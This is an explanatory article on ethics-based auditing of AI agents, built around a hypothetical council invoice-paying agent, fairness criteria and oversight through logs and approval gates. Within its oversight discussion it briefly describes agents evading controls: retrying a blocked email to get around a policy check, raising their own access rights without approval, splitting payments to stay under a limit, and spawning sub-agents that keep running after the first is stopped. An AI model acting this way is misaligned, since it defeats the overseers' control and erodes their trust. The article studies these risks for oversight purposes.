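# Ethical audits of AI agents: what they can establish and who acts on them

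## What is an ethical audit of an AI agent?

An ethical audit of an AI agent is a structured examination of what the agent does, and of how the organisation behind it governs it, against moral principles or norms written down in advance. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings with limited supervision. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments. It gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records and then emails someone information that should have stayed private. The next day, people want to know what happened, whether the agent broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. An audit is a way to answer those questions without relying only on the company's account.

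Financial accounting has long relied on audits, and computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on checking software against predefined standards, according to Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*. They credit Sandvig and colleagues with proposing in 2014 that algorithms be audited too. In one well-known case, ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that the US justice system used to predict reoffending, and found racial bias against defendants of colour (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). COMPAS produced predictions for people to act on, whereas an AI agent takes actions itself.

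### Agency comes in degrees

Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, declines to choose among the existing definitions. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) adopt in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describes an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. A thermostat arguably passes that test. Both works then turn to a graded account by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, under which a system has more agency the more it shows of four characteristics, particularly in combination:

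- *Underspecification*: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to get there.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

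Chan and colleagues illustrate agency with the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does all of this itself, so the user no longer chooses which papers matter. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long stretches without an operator, but they do one intended task in one building, so on this account they have autonomy but not agency.

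In a hypothetical example, a city council runs an agent that handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent checks each invoice against the order and the delivery note, pays correct ones of £5,000 or less by itself, and refers all larger ones to staff. The council has given it three goals: pay correct invoices within 30 days, pay no incorrect ones, and treat small suppliers fairly.

Ghanem and Al-Bander rate a procurement agent of roughly this kind high on all four dimensions, and a classifier that scores applications for a human decider low on all four. That is a little coarse for the council's agent as a whole. Directness of impact is high for payments up to £5,000 and lower above that, because larger payments go through a member of staff. Planning is modest. For example, the agent might hold an invoice, write to the supplier for a missing order number and return to it a week later.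 Goal-directedness is strong for the 30-day goal, which has a number attached, and weak for fairness, which nobody has quantified. But the agent has the most latitude on fairness, because the council has told it least about how to pursue that goal. Fairness is also the goal with the most moral content, and a purely financial audit would probably never cover it.

Chan and colleagues take seriously the objection that calling software an agent relieves people of responsibility. They answer that humans remain responsible, much as the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also make no claim about consciousness when they call software an agent. The auditee, meaning the party that has to answer for the audit's findings, is therefore the council and never the agent.

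### What makes an examination an audit

An audit is a structured examination of a named subject against stated criteria. It relies on recorded evidence and ends in a conclusion that others can check. Published definitions differ mainly in emphasis. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) stress that the process is systematic and independent and that the auditor reports the result to those with a stake in it. Verma and colleagues put more weight on the predefined standard. The subject can be a system, an organisation, a process or a mixture of these. Mökander and colleagues (2021) hold that the auditor need not be an outsider, so long as the audit runs outside the ordinary chain of command. How much independence this provides is a separate question.

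People often use "audit" for related activities that lack one of these elements. An evaluation measures how a system performs. TruthfulQA, for instance, is a set of 817 questions used to give a language model a percentage score for truthfulness, and even a high score does not imply that the model will be truthful in a specialised field. The score becomes audit evidence once someone has specified how truthful the system must be in its particular job.

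Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, often with software that raises an alert when a value leaves its permitted range. The council might set an alert for any supplier that receives two payments in a day. Neither an alert nor a month without one is a judgment on the system. Monitoring and auditing can overlap, however. Mökander and colleagues distinguish snapshot audits, which take place once or at intervals, from continuous audits, which follow performance over time, and they argue that systems of this kind need some continuous auditing.

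Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. If testers get the invoice agent to pay a forged invoice, they have shown that this can happen, but not how often it does or whether the council's safeguards fell short of any norm. An auditor can use such attacks as one method among several.

Certification produces an official document that attests to a status or level of achievement. It requires a predefined standard, a third party to issue the document, and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. An audit may provide the basis for a certificate, but it may also stay inside the organisation and not lead to one.

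Risk audits do not fit the definition neatly. A compliance auditor compares the subject with existing rules, whereas a risk auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. Someone auditing the council's agent for risks may start without a criterion for judging, say, the emails it writes to suppliers, but they will need one by the end to produce more than a list of concerns.

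### Ethics-based auditing

The academic literature calls an audit against moral norms "ethics-based auditing". *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) describes it as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms, and focuses on what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. In a longer article from the same year, Mökander and colleagues explain that they chose "ethics-based" because "ethical auditing" could be misread as conducting an audit ethically or using AI ethically to conduct one.

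Ethics-based auditing was proposed to help close the gap between principle and practice. More than 75 organisations had published ethics guidelines for AI, but software developers told interviewers that ethics was important in principle and remote from their daily work. The auditor identifies the values a system already embodies, rather than writing ethics into its code. The people in charge then have to examine and defend those values, but they decide what to do about them.

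Mökander and Floridi distinguish three approaches. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind decisions, a code audit examines the source code, and an impact audit examines the effects of the system's outputs. For the invoice agent, these would mean asking why the council has the agent hold invoices with a missing order number, reading the program that sends the payments, and measuring how long small and large suppliers wait to be paid.

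Amazon's recruitment tool shows why an auditor would want to examine a system's outputs as well as its purpose and code. As Mökander (2023) recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, the tool had learned from past résumés, most of them men's, and marked down résumés containing words associated with women. The harm was in its outputs. Its purpose, sorting applicants, was legitimate, and a reviewer would presumably have found no rule about women in its code.

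Code auditing reveals least when a language model drives the agent. The council's program might be a few hundred lines that pass text to the model and carry out its instructions. An auditor who read them would learn where payments leave the system, but almost nothing about why one supplier's invoice was held up for three weeks. In their 2023 article, Mökander and colleagues therefore use the term "model audits" and reserve source-code review for systems that follow explicit rules. For neural networks, auditors ask how developers designed the model, what data they trained it on and how it performs on benchmarks.

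Mökander and Floridi list 16 limits of ethical audits. Some are practical. Auditors may lack access, tests may not predict real-world behaviour, and nobody has settled who audits whom. Auditees can also cheat. The longer article cites Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated exhaust gases during emissions tests. An audit that finds a flaw may also change nothing if the auditee is powerful enough to ignore it.

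Better access would not remove an audit's conceptual limits. The literature contains more than six definitions of fairness, and some exclude one another. The council's agent could handle every invoice in strict order of arrival, or it could pay small suppliers first because a late payment hurts them more. An auditor can check whether the agent follows either rule, but choosing between them is outside the auditor's role. Mökander and his co-authors leave the choice to the organisation and count this flexibility as an advantage, provided the organisation states its choice publicly and justifies it. They also warn of "ethics shopping", the practice of picking principles to fit what one already does. A council that picks an undemanding definition will pass its own audit without any dishonesty, and publishing the definition guards against this only if someone outside the council reads it and objects.

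There was also little early evidence that ethical audits work. Mökander wrote in 2023 that most research had treated them as a theoretical proposition. He spent 12 months studying one audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, which also funded his doctorate. He added that without a shared understanding of what such an audit involves, claiming to have had one may do more harm than good by giving a false sense of security.

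### What an agent adds to the three layers

The 2023 blueprint by Mökander and colleagues divides auditing into three layers. A *governance audit* examines the procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities at the company that develops the language model. A *model audit* tests the model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, covering properties such as performance, robustness, truthfulness and how difficult it is to extract training data. An *application audit* examines whether a product that uses the model has a legal and ethical purpose, and how the product affects people over time. Each layer provides information for the others, so application auditors need to know the model's known weaknesses, and the developer should receive the application's logs.

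The blueprint was written when language models mostly produced text, and parts of it fit agents badly. According to the blueprint, an application auditor can usually manage with black-box access, comparing inputs with outputs. But this misses too much of what an agent does in between. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email, gets a person's approval and sends it. Someone who sees only the customer records that went in and the email that came out cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

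The blueprint also limits governance audits to developers. Mökander and colleagues considered extending them to the many firms that build on a model but decided this would be too difficult to implement. In the case of the invoice agent, that would exempt the council, which set the £5,000 limit, decides what the agent can access and assigns the staff who handle referrals. The exemption looks like a mistake for agents, at least where the deployer makes such important choices.

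*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that agentic systems use tools, store state and adapt their plans, and that an agent with deletion access may read too much into an instruction. The council's auditor therefore also has to examine three things that a text-writing model does not have: the agent's tools, its stored state and its changing plans.

*Tools* are the programs through which the agent acts: the bank interface, the supplier register and the email account. A fault in any of them causes a fault in the agent's conduct. Ghanem and Al-Bander list the tool layer among the components that affect a system's behaviour, along with the model, its training data, its safety filters and its hosting.

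*Permissions* determine what those tools will let the agent do. If the bank interface enforces the £5,000 limit per payment and not per invoice, the agent could settle a £9,000 invoice in two payments of £4,500 without anyone's consent. Permissions can also change. Nirupam Samanta, writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a hypothetical agent that raises its own access rights for 30 minutes to finish a job. There is no ticket or human approval, only a log line recording that the increase was temporary.

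*Memory* is the information the agent keeps from one case to the next. Suppose the agent stores a note that a small builder's invoices tend to contain mistakes, and then starts checking that builder's invoices last. The builder now waits longer than its competitors, even though nobody has changed the model or the instructions. A test of a fresh copy of the agent would miss this because the copy wouldn't have the note.

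An ethical audit of an AI agent examines a specific configuration: the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory that make up the agent at a given time. The product name alone does not identify this configuration.

### The five parts of a conclusion

For others to be able to check a conclusion, the auditor has to state its subject, criterion and evidence, the period it covers, and how confident they are in it. Nian and colleagues propose a similar verdict for single actions, which covers the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from tampering. For an agent that has handled thousands of cases, the auditor also has to declare the scope of the evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander supply the details to include: whether the observation ran to completion, which population the records came from, and what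 the auditor left out and why.

The level of confidence is the easiest part of an audit report to leave vague. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest, limited assurance, typically involves a few weeks' work with API access to the model and a little non-public information. The highest requires continuous verification designed to catch active deception. A favourable finding at the highest level would deserve much more trust than the same finding at the lowest.

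Here is a well-formed conclusion about the invoice agent, with invented figures:

> *From 1 March to 31 May the council's invoice agent, in the configuration listed in the annex, met the council's criterion that it pay at least 95% of correct invoices of £5,000 or less within 30 days of receipt. We drew 640 invoices at random from the 24,000 of that size received in the period, and found 600 of them correct when we checked them against orders and delivery notes. Bank statements up to 30 June show that the agent paid 588 of the 600 (98%) in time. Allowing for sampling error, the true share lies between about 96% and 99%, with 95% confidence. The council changed no model, instruction, tool or permission in the period; the agent's memory grew daily. We did not examine larger invoices.*

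Another auditor could draw a fresh sample and prove this conclusion wrong. The bank statements matter because they do not come from the agent. The conclusion does not establish whether the agent paid any of the 40 incorrect invoices, which is the subject of the council's second goal, and it does not cover June.

An empty conclusion might read:

> *We have reviewed the council's AI agent and are satisfied that it operates ethically, treats suppliers fairly and reflects best practice.*

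The second statement is broader and sounds more reassuring than the first, but it doesn't specify a configuration, a period or any evidence. "Fairly" could also refer to any of several mutually exclusive definitions, so no payment the agent made could contradict the statement.

Nian and colleagues insist on a third outcome besides pass and fail, *undecidable*, for cases where the record lacks a field that the policy depends on. If the council's payment data do not show which suppliers are small, an auditor cannot reach a finding on the third goal, however many invoices they read. Even with that field, someone would first have to decide what treating a small supplier fairly requires.

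## How is an ethical principle turned into something an auditor can check?

The council wants its invoice agent to treat small suppliers fairly, but an auditor can't check that until someone has made three decisions. Someone has to pick a *criterion*, a version of the principle specific enough for evidence to show whether the agent met it. They also need a *measure*, the quantity that the auditor will work out from the evidence, and a *threshold*, the value that separates a pass from a fail. For the council's three goals the result might look like this, with invented thresholds:

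| Goal | Criterion | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay correct invoices within 30 days | The agent pays each correct invoice of £5,000 or less within 30 days of receipt | Share of correct invoices paid in time | At least 95% |
| Pay no incorrect invoices | The agent pays no invoice that conflicts with the order or the delivery note | Share of incorrect invoices paid | At most 0.5% |
| Treat small suppliers fairly | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

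Even the two easy rows involve choices. The council's first goal has no exceptions, but the 95% threshold allows the agent to pay one in twenty correct invoices late. The second goal is to pay no incorrect invoices, but the threshold allows a few because a sample without incorrect payments can't prove that there are none outside it. A supplier who reads only the goals will expect more than the audit checks.

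### Five stages from principle to finding

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that a company's own auditors can follow before a product launches. It illustrates the procedure with an invented consultancy that has declared five ethical principles, including safety and non-discrimination. One client wants software that triggers a photo booth's camera when it detects a smile, and another wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

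In the *scoping* stage, the auditors confirm which principles apply and ask who the product could affect and how. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. They produce an ethical review and a social impact assessment. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers can't always see their own assumptions.

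*Mapping* means finding out who built what and interviewing them. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing in advance how a design could fail and what would follow. At this stage, a principle starts to become a criterion. For the screening tool, "safety" comes to mean avoiding both false alarms, which can break up a family, and missed cases, which can leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues treat the choice of which error to reduce first as a question about values, which nobody can answer without saying whose values they are using.

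During *artifact collection*, auditors gather the documents the developers should have written and note which are missing. These documents help them decide what to test. In the photo booth example, the description of the training data shows that 77.8% of the people pictured were 45 or younger, so the auditors would have good reason to test the detector on older faces.

In the next stage, *testing*, the auditors run the system, partly on inputs designed to make it fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the last stage, *reflection*, they compare the results with the principles and agree with the engineers on what to fix. The smile detector might need retraining on more varied faces, or the consultancy might cancel the screening tool.

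Thresholds are the weak point of the procedure. Raji and colleagues expect the technical team to ask how close the results for different groups have to be. They leave the question open, suggesting only that ethics could develop tolerances like those in safety engineering. In their account, the question comes up after the auditors have presented their findings, when everyone already knows which thresholds the product would pass. The council would do better to set its thresholds before anyone draws a sample.

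When scoping the audit of the invoice agent, auditors would ask suppliers how a refused invoice affects them. A small builder might be unable to pay wages that month, whereas a wrongly paid invoice costs the council money it may not recover. During artifact collection, the auditors would check whether the payment data identify small suppliers.

### Two fairness criteria that conflict

Suppose the data do identify small suppliers, and the auditor examines 5,000 invoices from small suppliers and 5,000 from large ones. The faulty invoices make up 10% of the small suppliers' total and 4% of the large suppliers'. The agent refuses every faulty invoice and also refuses 2% of the correct ones in each group.

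The agent therefore refuses 90 of the small suppliers' 4,500 correct invoices and pays the other 4,410, which is 88.2% of all the invoices those suppliers sent. It refuses 96 of the large suppliers' 4,800 correct invoices and pays the other 4,704, which is 94.1% of all the invoices they sent.

Whether this is fair depends on the criterion. The agent meets a standard of equal error rates, because a correct invoice has the same 2% chance of refusal whoever sent it, but it fails a standard of equal payment rates, which differ by almost six percentage points.

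The council can't simply ask for both. Let *c* be the share of correct invoices that the agent pays and *f* the share of faulty ones, and suppose that each is the same for both groups, so that the error rates are equal. The payment rates are then

- small suppliers: 0.90*c* + 0.10*f*
- large suppliers: 0.96*c* + 0.04*f*

The difference is 0.06(*c* − *f*), which is zero only when *c* equals *f*. In that case the agent pays faulty invoices at the same rate as correct ones, so it isn't checking them.

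The agent could pay both groups at the same rate if its error rates were allowed to differ, but it would make more errors. To raise small suppliers' payment rate to 94.1%, it would have to pay 294 more of their invoices. It had wrongly refused only 90, so at least 204 of the extra payments would go to faulty invoices. Alternatively, it could lower large suppliers' payment rate to 88.2% by refusing another 294 of their correct invoices. That would raise their wrongful refusal rate from 2% to 8.1%, and small suppliers would receive no more money than before.

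Better software wouldn't resolve the conflict. Even an agent that paid every correct invoice and no faulty ones would pay 90% of small suppliers' invoices and 96% of large suppliers', a slightly wider gap than before. The conflict comes from the different fault rates and would disappear if they became equal.

Equal error rates look like the better criterion for the agent itself, since it has no control over what suppliers send. The payment gap still deserves the council's attention. Perhaps many of the small suppliers' "faults" are order numbers left out because the council's own form makes them easy to overlook. In that case the unfairness would lie in the form, or in the decision to count a missing number as a fault, and an auditor who looked only at error rates would miss it. Someone at the council has to decide which criterion the agent must meet, because calculation can't settle that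 choice.

### Where the norms come from

An auditor can look for norms in the law, in the deployer's own code, in the developer's published specification of how its model should behave, and among the people affected.

The law's advantage is that the auditee can't opt out of it, but it doesn't cover conduct that is legal but objectionable, and it leaves out much of the detail. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, pointed out that the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, would require conformity assessments only for "high-risk" systems, and that most systems would not be in that class. Even where the Act applies, an auditor may have to decide how to measure compliance. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, observe that the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't specify what counts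 as robustness to changes of wording.

A deployer's code is closer to the job, but the deployer writes it and can leave out anything it doesn't want measured. The code can also be too vague to test. The drug company AstraZeneca published five principles for data and AI and broke each one down into more concrete statements. Under "fair", it promises to treat people "fairly and equitably" in the design, process and outcomes of its systems. An auditor can tell from this where fairness applies, but not whether to test for equal error rates or equal payment rates.

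Some developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the public texts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "moral compression" to describe what such documents lose. They turn different moral languages, disagreements about particular situations and possible harms into a portable principle, label, score or ranked list. A developer can train and test a model against a list, but words such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict within a single case and mean different things to different groups. Such a document also covers a model that thousands of organisations may use, so it would hardly settle whether a council should pay a small builder before a large contractor.

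The people affected know about harms that nobody else has thought of, so Raji and colleagues want them in the ethical review. But they can't supply a single answer. Small suppliers would probably like to be paid first, large suppliers and local taxpayers may object, and the council will mostly hear from those who have time to attend a meeting. In Raji and colleagues' procedure, the people affected also review a product against principles the company has already declared. They can show that a principle works badly in practice, but they have no power to replace it.

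### What AstraZeneca's auditors examined

AstraZeneca's board published its principles in November 2020, and an outside professional services firm audited the company against them in the last quarter of 2021. The researchers Mökander and Floridi sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance of AI and looked more closely at selected projects. They relied on interviews and sample documents, and did not test any AI system or review source code, datasets or outputs in detail. One employee told the researchers that he or she didn't see what the audit had to do with AI. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours.

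Much of the difficulty was deciding what the principles applied to. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. The company settled on examples instead of a definition. The principles cover an automated test that helps assign patients to arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that someone runs during data analysis.

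This was pragmatic, but it left AstraZeneca without a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to choose which projects to examine closely. That limits what anyone can infer from the findings, because even honest managers may put forward their tidier projects.

The company's divisions also understood risk differently. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of financial and contractual risks. Where AstraZeneca had bought a system or developed it with a partner, neither its staff nor the auditors could fully see how the supplier had trained it. The company spent over six months writing the principles and another year spreading them, but staff in parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document when the audit took place.

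The auditors preferred open-ended questions to yes-or-no checklists, and the most productive moments came when they and the company's experts argued over how to measure a property such as fairness. Mökander and Floridi conclude that metrics serve mainly to prompt such discussion, not to decide whether a system is "ethical". That may well be the best use of metrics inside a company, but it doesn't set a threshold, so an outsider has no finding to check.

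Mökander and Floridi accept that auditing processes alone can't produce verifiable claims about the effects of autonomous systems over time. They did not try to measure whether the AstraZeneca audit changed how any of the company's systems behaved. An auditor who examined the council in a similar way could confirm that it had a fairness policy and a named person in charge of it, without noticing that the council's agent pays 88.2% of small suppliers' invoices and 94.1% of large suppliers'.

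### Asking the model moral questions

Other researchers have instead audited the model by itself, outside any organisation. Chun and Elkins (2024), in *Informed AI Regulation*, put 14 dilemmas to eight language models in mid-2023. One was whether a soldier should obey an order that may be illegal. Each model had to list the relevant factors, give each one a weight and choose between two actions.

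The models are long out of date, but the study shows what such an audit can and can't establish. Chun and Elkins judged GPT-4's reasoning the most sophisticated. Google's Bard gave a robbery 20 points in favour and 30 against, then called the case evenly balanced. Chun and Elkins were most troubled that the models agreed on obeying the possibly illegal order, but their published results show less agreement than that. GPT-4 chose obedience with 51% confidence, Bard and one version of the Falcon model made no choice, and another version of Falcon refused to answer.

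Chun and Elkins also reworded some dilemmas after the first round to get more disagreement, so their results don't show how often the models would disagree in general. And they set no criterion in advance that a model could fail. Their study is better described as a comparison of the values the models expressed.

In a 2026 study, the same two researchers, Elkins and Chun, found a more basic problem, which is that a model's answer could depend on whether a statement was phrased positively or negatively. They gave 16 newer models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 series, each proposal in two forms, for example that a hospital *should* or *should not* override a patient's refusal of treatment. A model that agrees with the first statement ought to disagree with the second, so they scored disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Four small open models supported the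 proposed actions 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% when it said "should not". Most commercial models were more consistent, but agreement among all the models fell from 73% to 59%.

These figures overstate the swing because rejecting a prohibition isn't the same as endorsing the action, and Elkins and Chun treat them as upper bounds. People who read a sample of the responses confirmed that the instability was real and found that the model's reasoning contradicted its decision in 13% of cases.

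Elkins and Chun propose an index of sensitivity to phrasing, calculated as the highest rate of support across phrasings minus the lowest. A model whose support ranged from 24% to 77% would score 0.53, and a perfectly stable one would score 0. An audit that uses only one phrasing, as the 2023 tests did, can report a moral position that another phrasing would reverse. The study covers only opinions about what other people should do, so it does not show whether an agent's obedience to its own instructions is equally sensitive to phrasing.

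### Acceptable answers and moral competence

Even a model that gives acceptable, stable answers might give them for the wrong reasons. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral *performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that existing tests don't establish competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors teaches.

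One reason is that models have already been trained on most of the moral questions experts have devised, along with commentary on the answers. Haas and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the "facsimile problem". As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarises it, nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to reflect.

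Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that the models haven't seen, in several wordings and formats, with details that testers can swap. Some swaps should change the answer. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when it's part of planning a surprise party. Other swaps, such as moving the deception from a Monday to a Tuesday, should make no difference. An auditor could test the council's agent the same way by altering one detail of an invoice at a time. The agent's decision should change if the delivery note is removed, but not if the supplier's surname is changed.

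There is some evidence that models do this poorly. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, report that several models did worse than people at separating the morally relevant features of a case from irrelevant detail. Such tests are also hard to mark. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) argues against using one language model to judge another, because the testers would first have to know that the judge was morally sensitive. Some testers instead measure which values a model favours and assume that it can apply norms, which *Position* (2026) identifies as a recurring failure in the field. A model might rank fairness above efficiency and still fail to identify which of the two fairness criteria the council has adopted.

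How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. If the agent paid 98% of a quarter's correct invoices on time, that figure stands regardless of what went on inside the model or what a test of competence would show. Competence matters for cases unlike any in the sample, such as a supplier in a flooded town who asks for early payment. Good performance on ordinary invoices is weak evidence of how the agent would handle that request.

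### Does moral disagreement make the audit arbitrary?

Even careful, well-meaning people disagree about morality. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar hold in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable moral pluralism rules out a definitive set of right answers. If so, an auditor who fails an agent on fairness may seem only to have recorded a difference of opinion.

The usual reply is that an auditor can hold an organisation to norms it has declared. Suppose the council has published a rule that wrongful refusal rates for small and large suppliers must be within one percentage point of each other. Whether the council met that criterion is a question of fact, so a critic who thinks the criterion is mistaken can still agree with the auditor about the result.

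Some checks don't need a declaration. A model's view on overriding a patient's refusal, for example, shouldn't depend on whether the question contains the word "not". Tests like this can show that a model has no stable position to assess, but they can't show that a stable position is a good one, since an agent that refused every invoice from a small supplier would also be consistent.

A pass then means only that the agent met the council's criterion, which is a weaker claim than that it treated suppliers fairly. The same agent, handling the same invoices, would pass if the council had declared equal error rates and fail if it had declared equal payment rates. The organisation now makes the disputed choice of criterion, and it may go "ethics shopping" by picking one that its agent already meets. If it declares only that it will be "fair", the auditor has to choose what that means and is again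 open to the charge of arbitrariness.

The auditor can limit the damage by getting the council to commit to a criterion before the tests begin, and by also publishing the results for the criterion the council rejected. Suppliers would then see that the agent wrongly refused 2% of correct invoices in each group, but paid 88.2% of small suppliers' invoices and 94.1% of large suppliers'. They could use both results to dispute the council's choice.

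## Which of an agent's decisions need to be seen, and which need approval first?

To work out how often the invoice agent wrongly refuses small suppliers, an auditor needs a record of each refusal but doesn't need anyone to have approved it in advance. *Visibility* here means that someone can later see a decision, and *control* means that someone can stop it before it takes effect. An organisation can have either without the other. If a council officer approves a payment but the system doesn't store what was on her screen, she has control over the payment, but an auditor can't tell what she agreed to. A complete log of payments gives visibility, but it won't stop a fraudulent payment from going out.

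Recording an agent's decisions is usually less of a burden than approving them, because approval takes staff time and holds up the work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, which arguably makes them easier to inspect than human agents, although they act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. This suggests recording almost everything the invoice agent does and keeping approval gates, where it must wait for a person's consent, for decisions that nobody could put right afterwards.

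### What makes a decision need more oversight

The clearest reason to require approval first is that an action can't easily be undone. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The size of the possible loss matters too. The council could write off a wrongly paid £40 invoice but probably not a wrongly paid £400,000 one.

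Some decisions affect people who never agreed to deal with the agent. A builder's subcontractor may get paid only when the council pays the builder, and may not know that an agent is involved. Someone in that position can't negotiate safeguards or watch for mistakes, so the council has to watch for them. Decisions with legal effect, such as accepting a contract or formally accusing a supplier of fraud, need a person with the authority to make them.

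New permissions should require approval because they widen what the agent can do afterwards. Delegating to other agents raises a similar problem. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns that an agent might call copies of itself or set up specialised sub-agents, each of which can malfunction separately. Stopping the first agent may not stop the others, and when the paper was written there was no way to tell when an agent had created another.

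Unfamiliar circumstances are harder to write into a rule. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent allowed to issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund below the limit can still be wrong, perhaps because the company has temporarily suspended refunds. They propose software that checks every action against the agent's permissions, its owner's rules and the rules of the site it acts on, and applies the strictest of the three verdicts. This is a design without evidence from use, and it catches only the circumstances that somebody has described.

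Approving decisions one at a time is a poor way to catch harms that appear late or only across many cases, which Chan and colleagues call *delayed* or *diffuse*. An agent that hires staff for years might entrench a bias that no single appointment reveals. A council officer could approve every one of the invoice agent's decisions without noticing the gap between small and large suppliers' payment rates. Someone has to read the records in bulk to find it.

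### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues define visibility more broadly, as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assess three ways to get it.

An *agent identifier* shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Its designers have to choose which outputs carry it and who can see it. The invoice agent's emails could include a notice for suppliers, while its payment requests could carry a code that only the bank reads. A fuller version, the "agent card", might list the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people responsible for it. The bank could then turn away agents that lack certain security guarantees. An identifier also gives a supplier whose invoice was refused somewhere to direct a complaint, though it doesn't show why the agent refused it.

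*Real-time monitoring* suits breaches of clear rules, such as a payment over the limit or a leak of bank details, because the software must detect the problem immediately. The software need not store anything, just as a filter can delete an abusive message without keeping a copy. Monitoring can also be used to control an agent's actions. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing unusually large transactions until the user confirms them, as banks do when they suspect fraud. Monitoring several agents together could also reveal signs of collusion, such as prices that move in step.

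*Activity logs* record an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. The council's log would show how a reply from the bank affected the agent's next step, while the bank's log would show what the agent asked for. The bank's log is valuable to an auditor partly because the council can't edit it. To trace delayed harms, organisations may have to keep an agent's logs long after they retire it and link them to its successor's. Logs may still not contain enough information to reconstruct a decision.

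More detailed records also intrude more on privacy, because the log of an agent that does much of a person's work shows much of what that person does. Chan and colleagues would therefore limit both the detail and the number of records that each reader can obtain. A regulator might see monthly totals, for instance, but have to show a compelling need before seeing a named supplier's file. They present all three measures as options whose feasibility needs more research, and acknowledge that people who run downloaded models themselves could bypass the companies best placed to apply them.

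### Official guidance

In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) published an addendum on agentic AI to its technical standard for government. It is firmer about watching agents than about approving their actions in advance. Agencies must put a person *in the loop*, usually to approve actions, or *on the loop*, to observe a system that runs by itself and intervene when needed. They must also enable human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions, and continuously monitor whether each agent stays within its permissions. But the addendum uses "should" rather than "must" for keeping approvals for high-impact tools and making sure that agents can't bypass them.

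Singapore's guidance puts more weight on approval. IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions, as well as any checkpoints users set for themselves. An atypical action might be choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments, so on a literal reading staff would have to approve every invoice the council's agent pays. But elsewhere IMDA gives a payment "above a predefined amount" as the trigger for approval, and it calls continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. The guidance therefore supports arguments both for and against the council's £5,000 limit.

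In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of request to its IT helpdesk by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was feasible. An agent handles the lowest tier, 60% of requests, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

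This is the company's own account. The lowest tier includes requests for access, which the company treats as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw someone's access, but that person will still know what they have read. Anyone who sorts decisions by reversibility should ask whether the consequences can be undone, as well as the setting.

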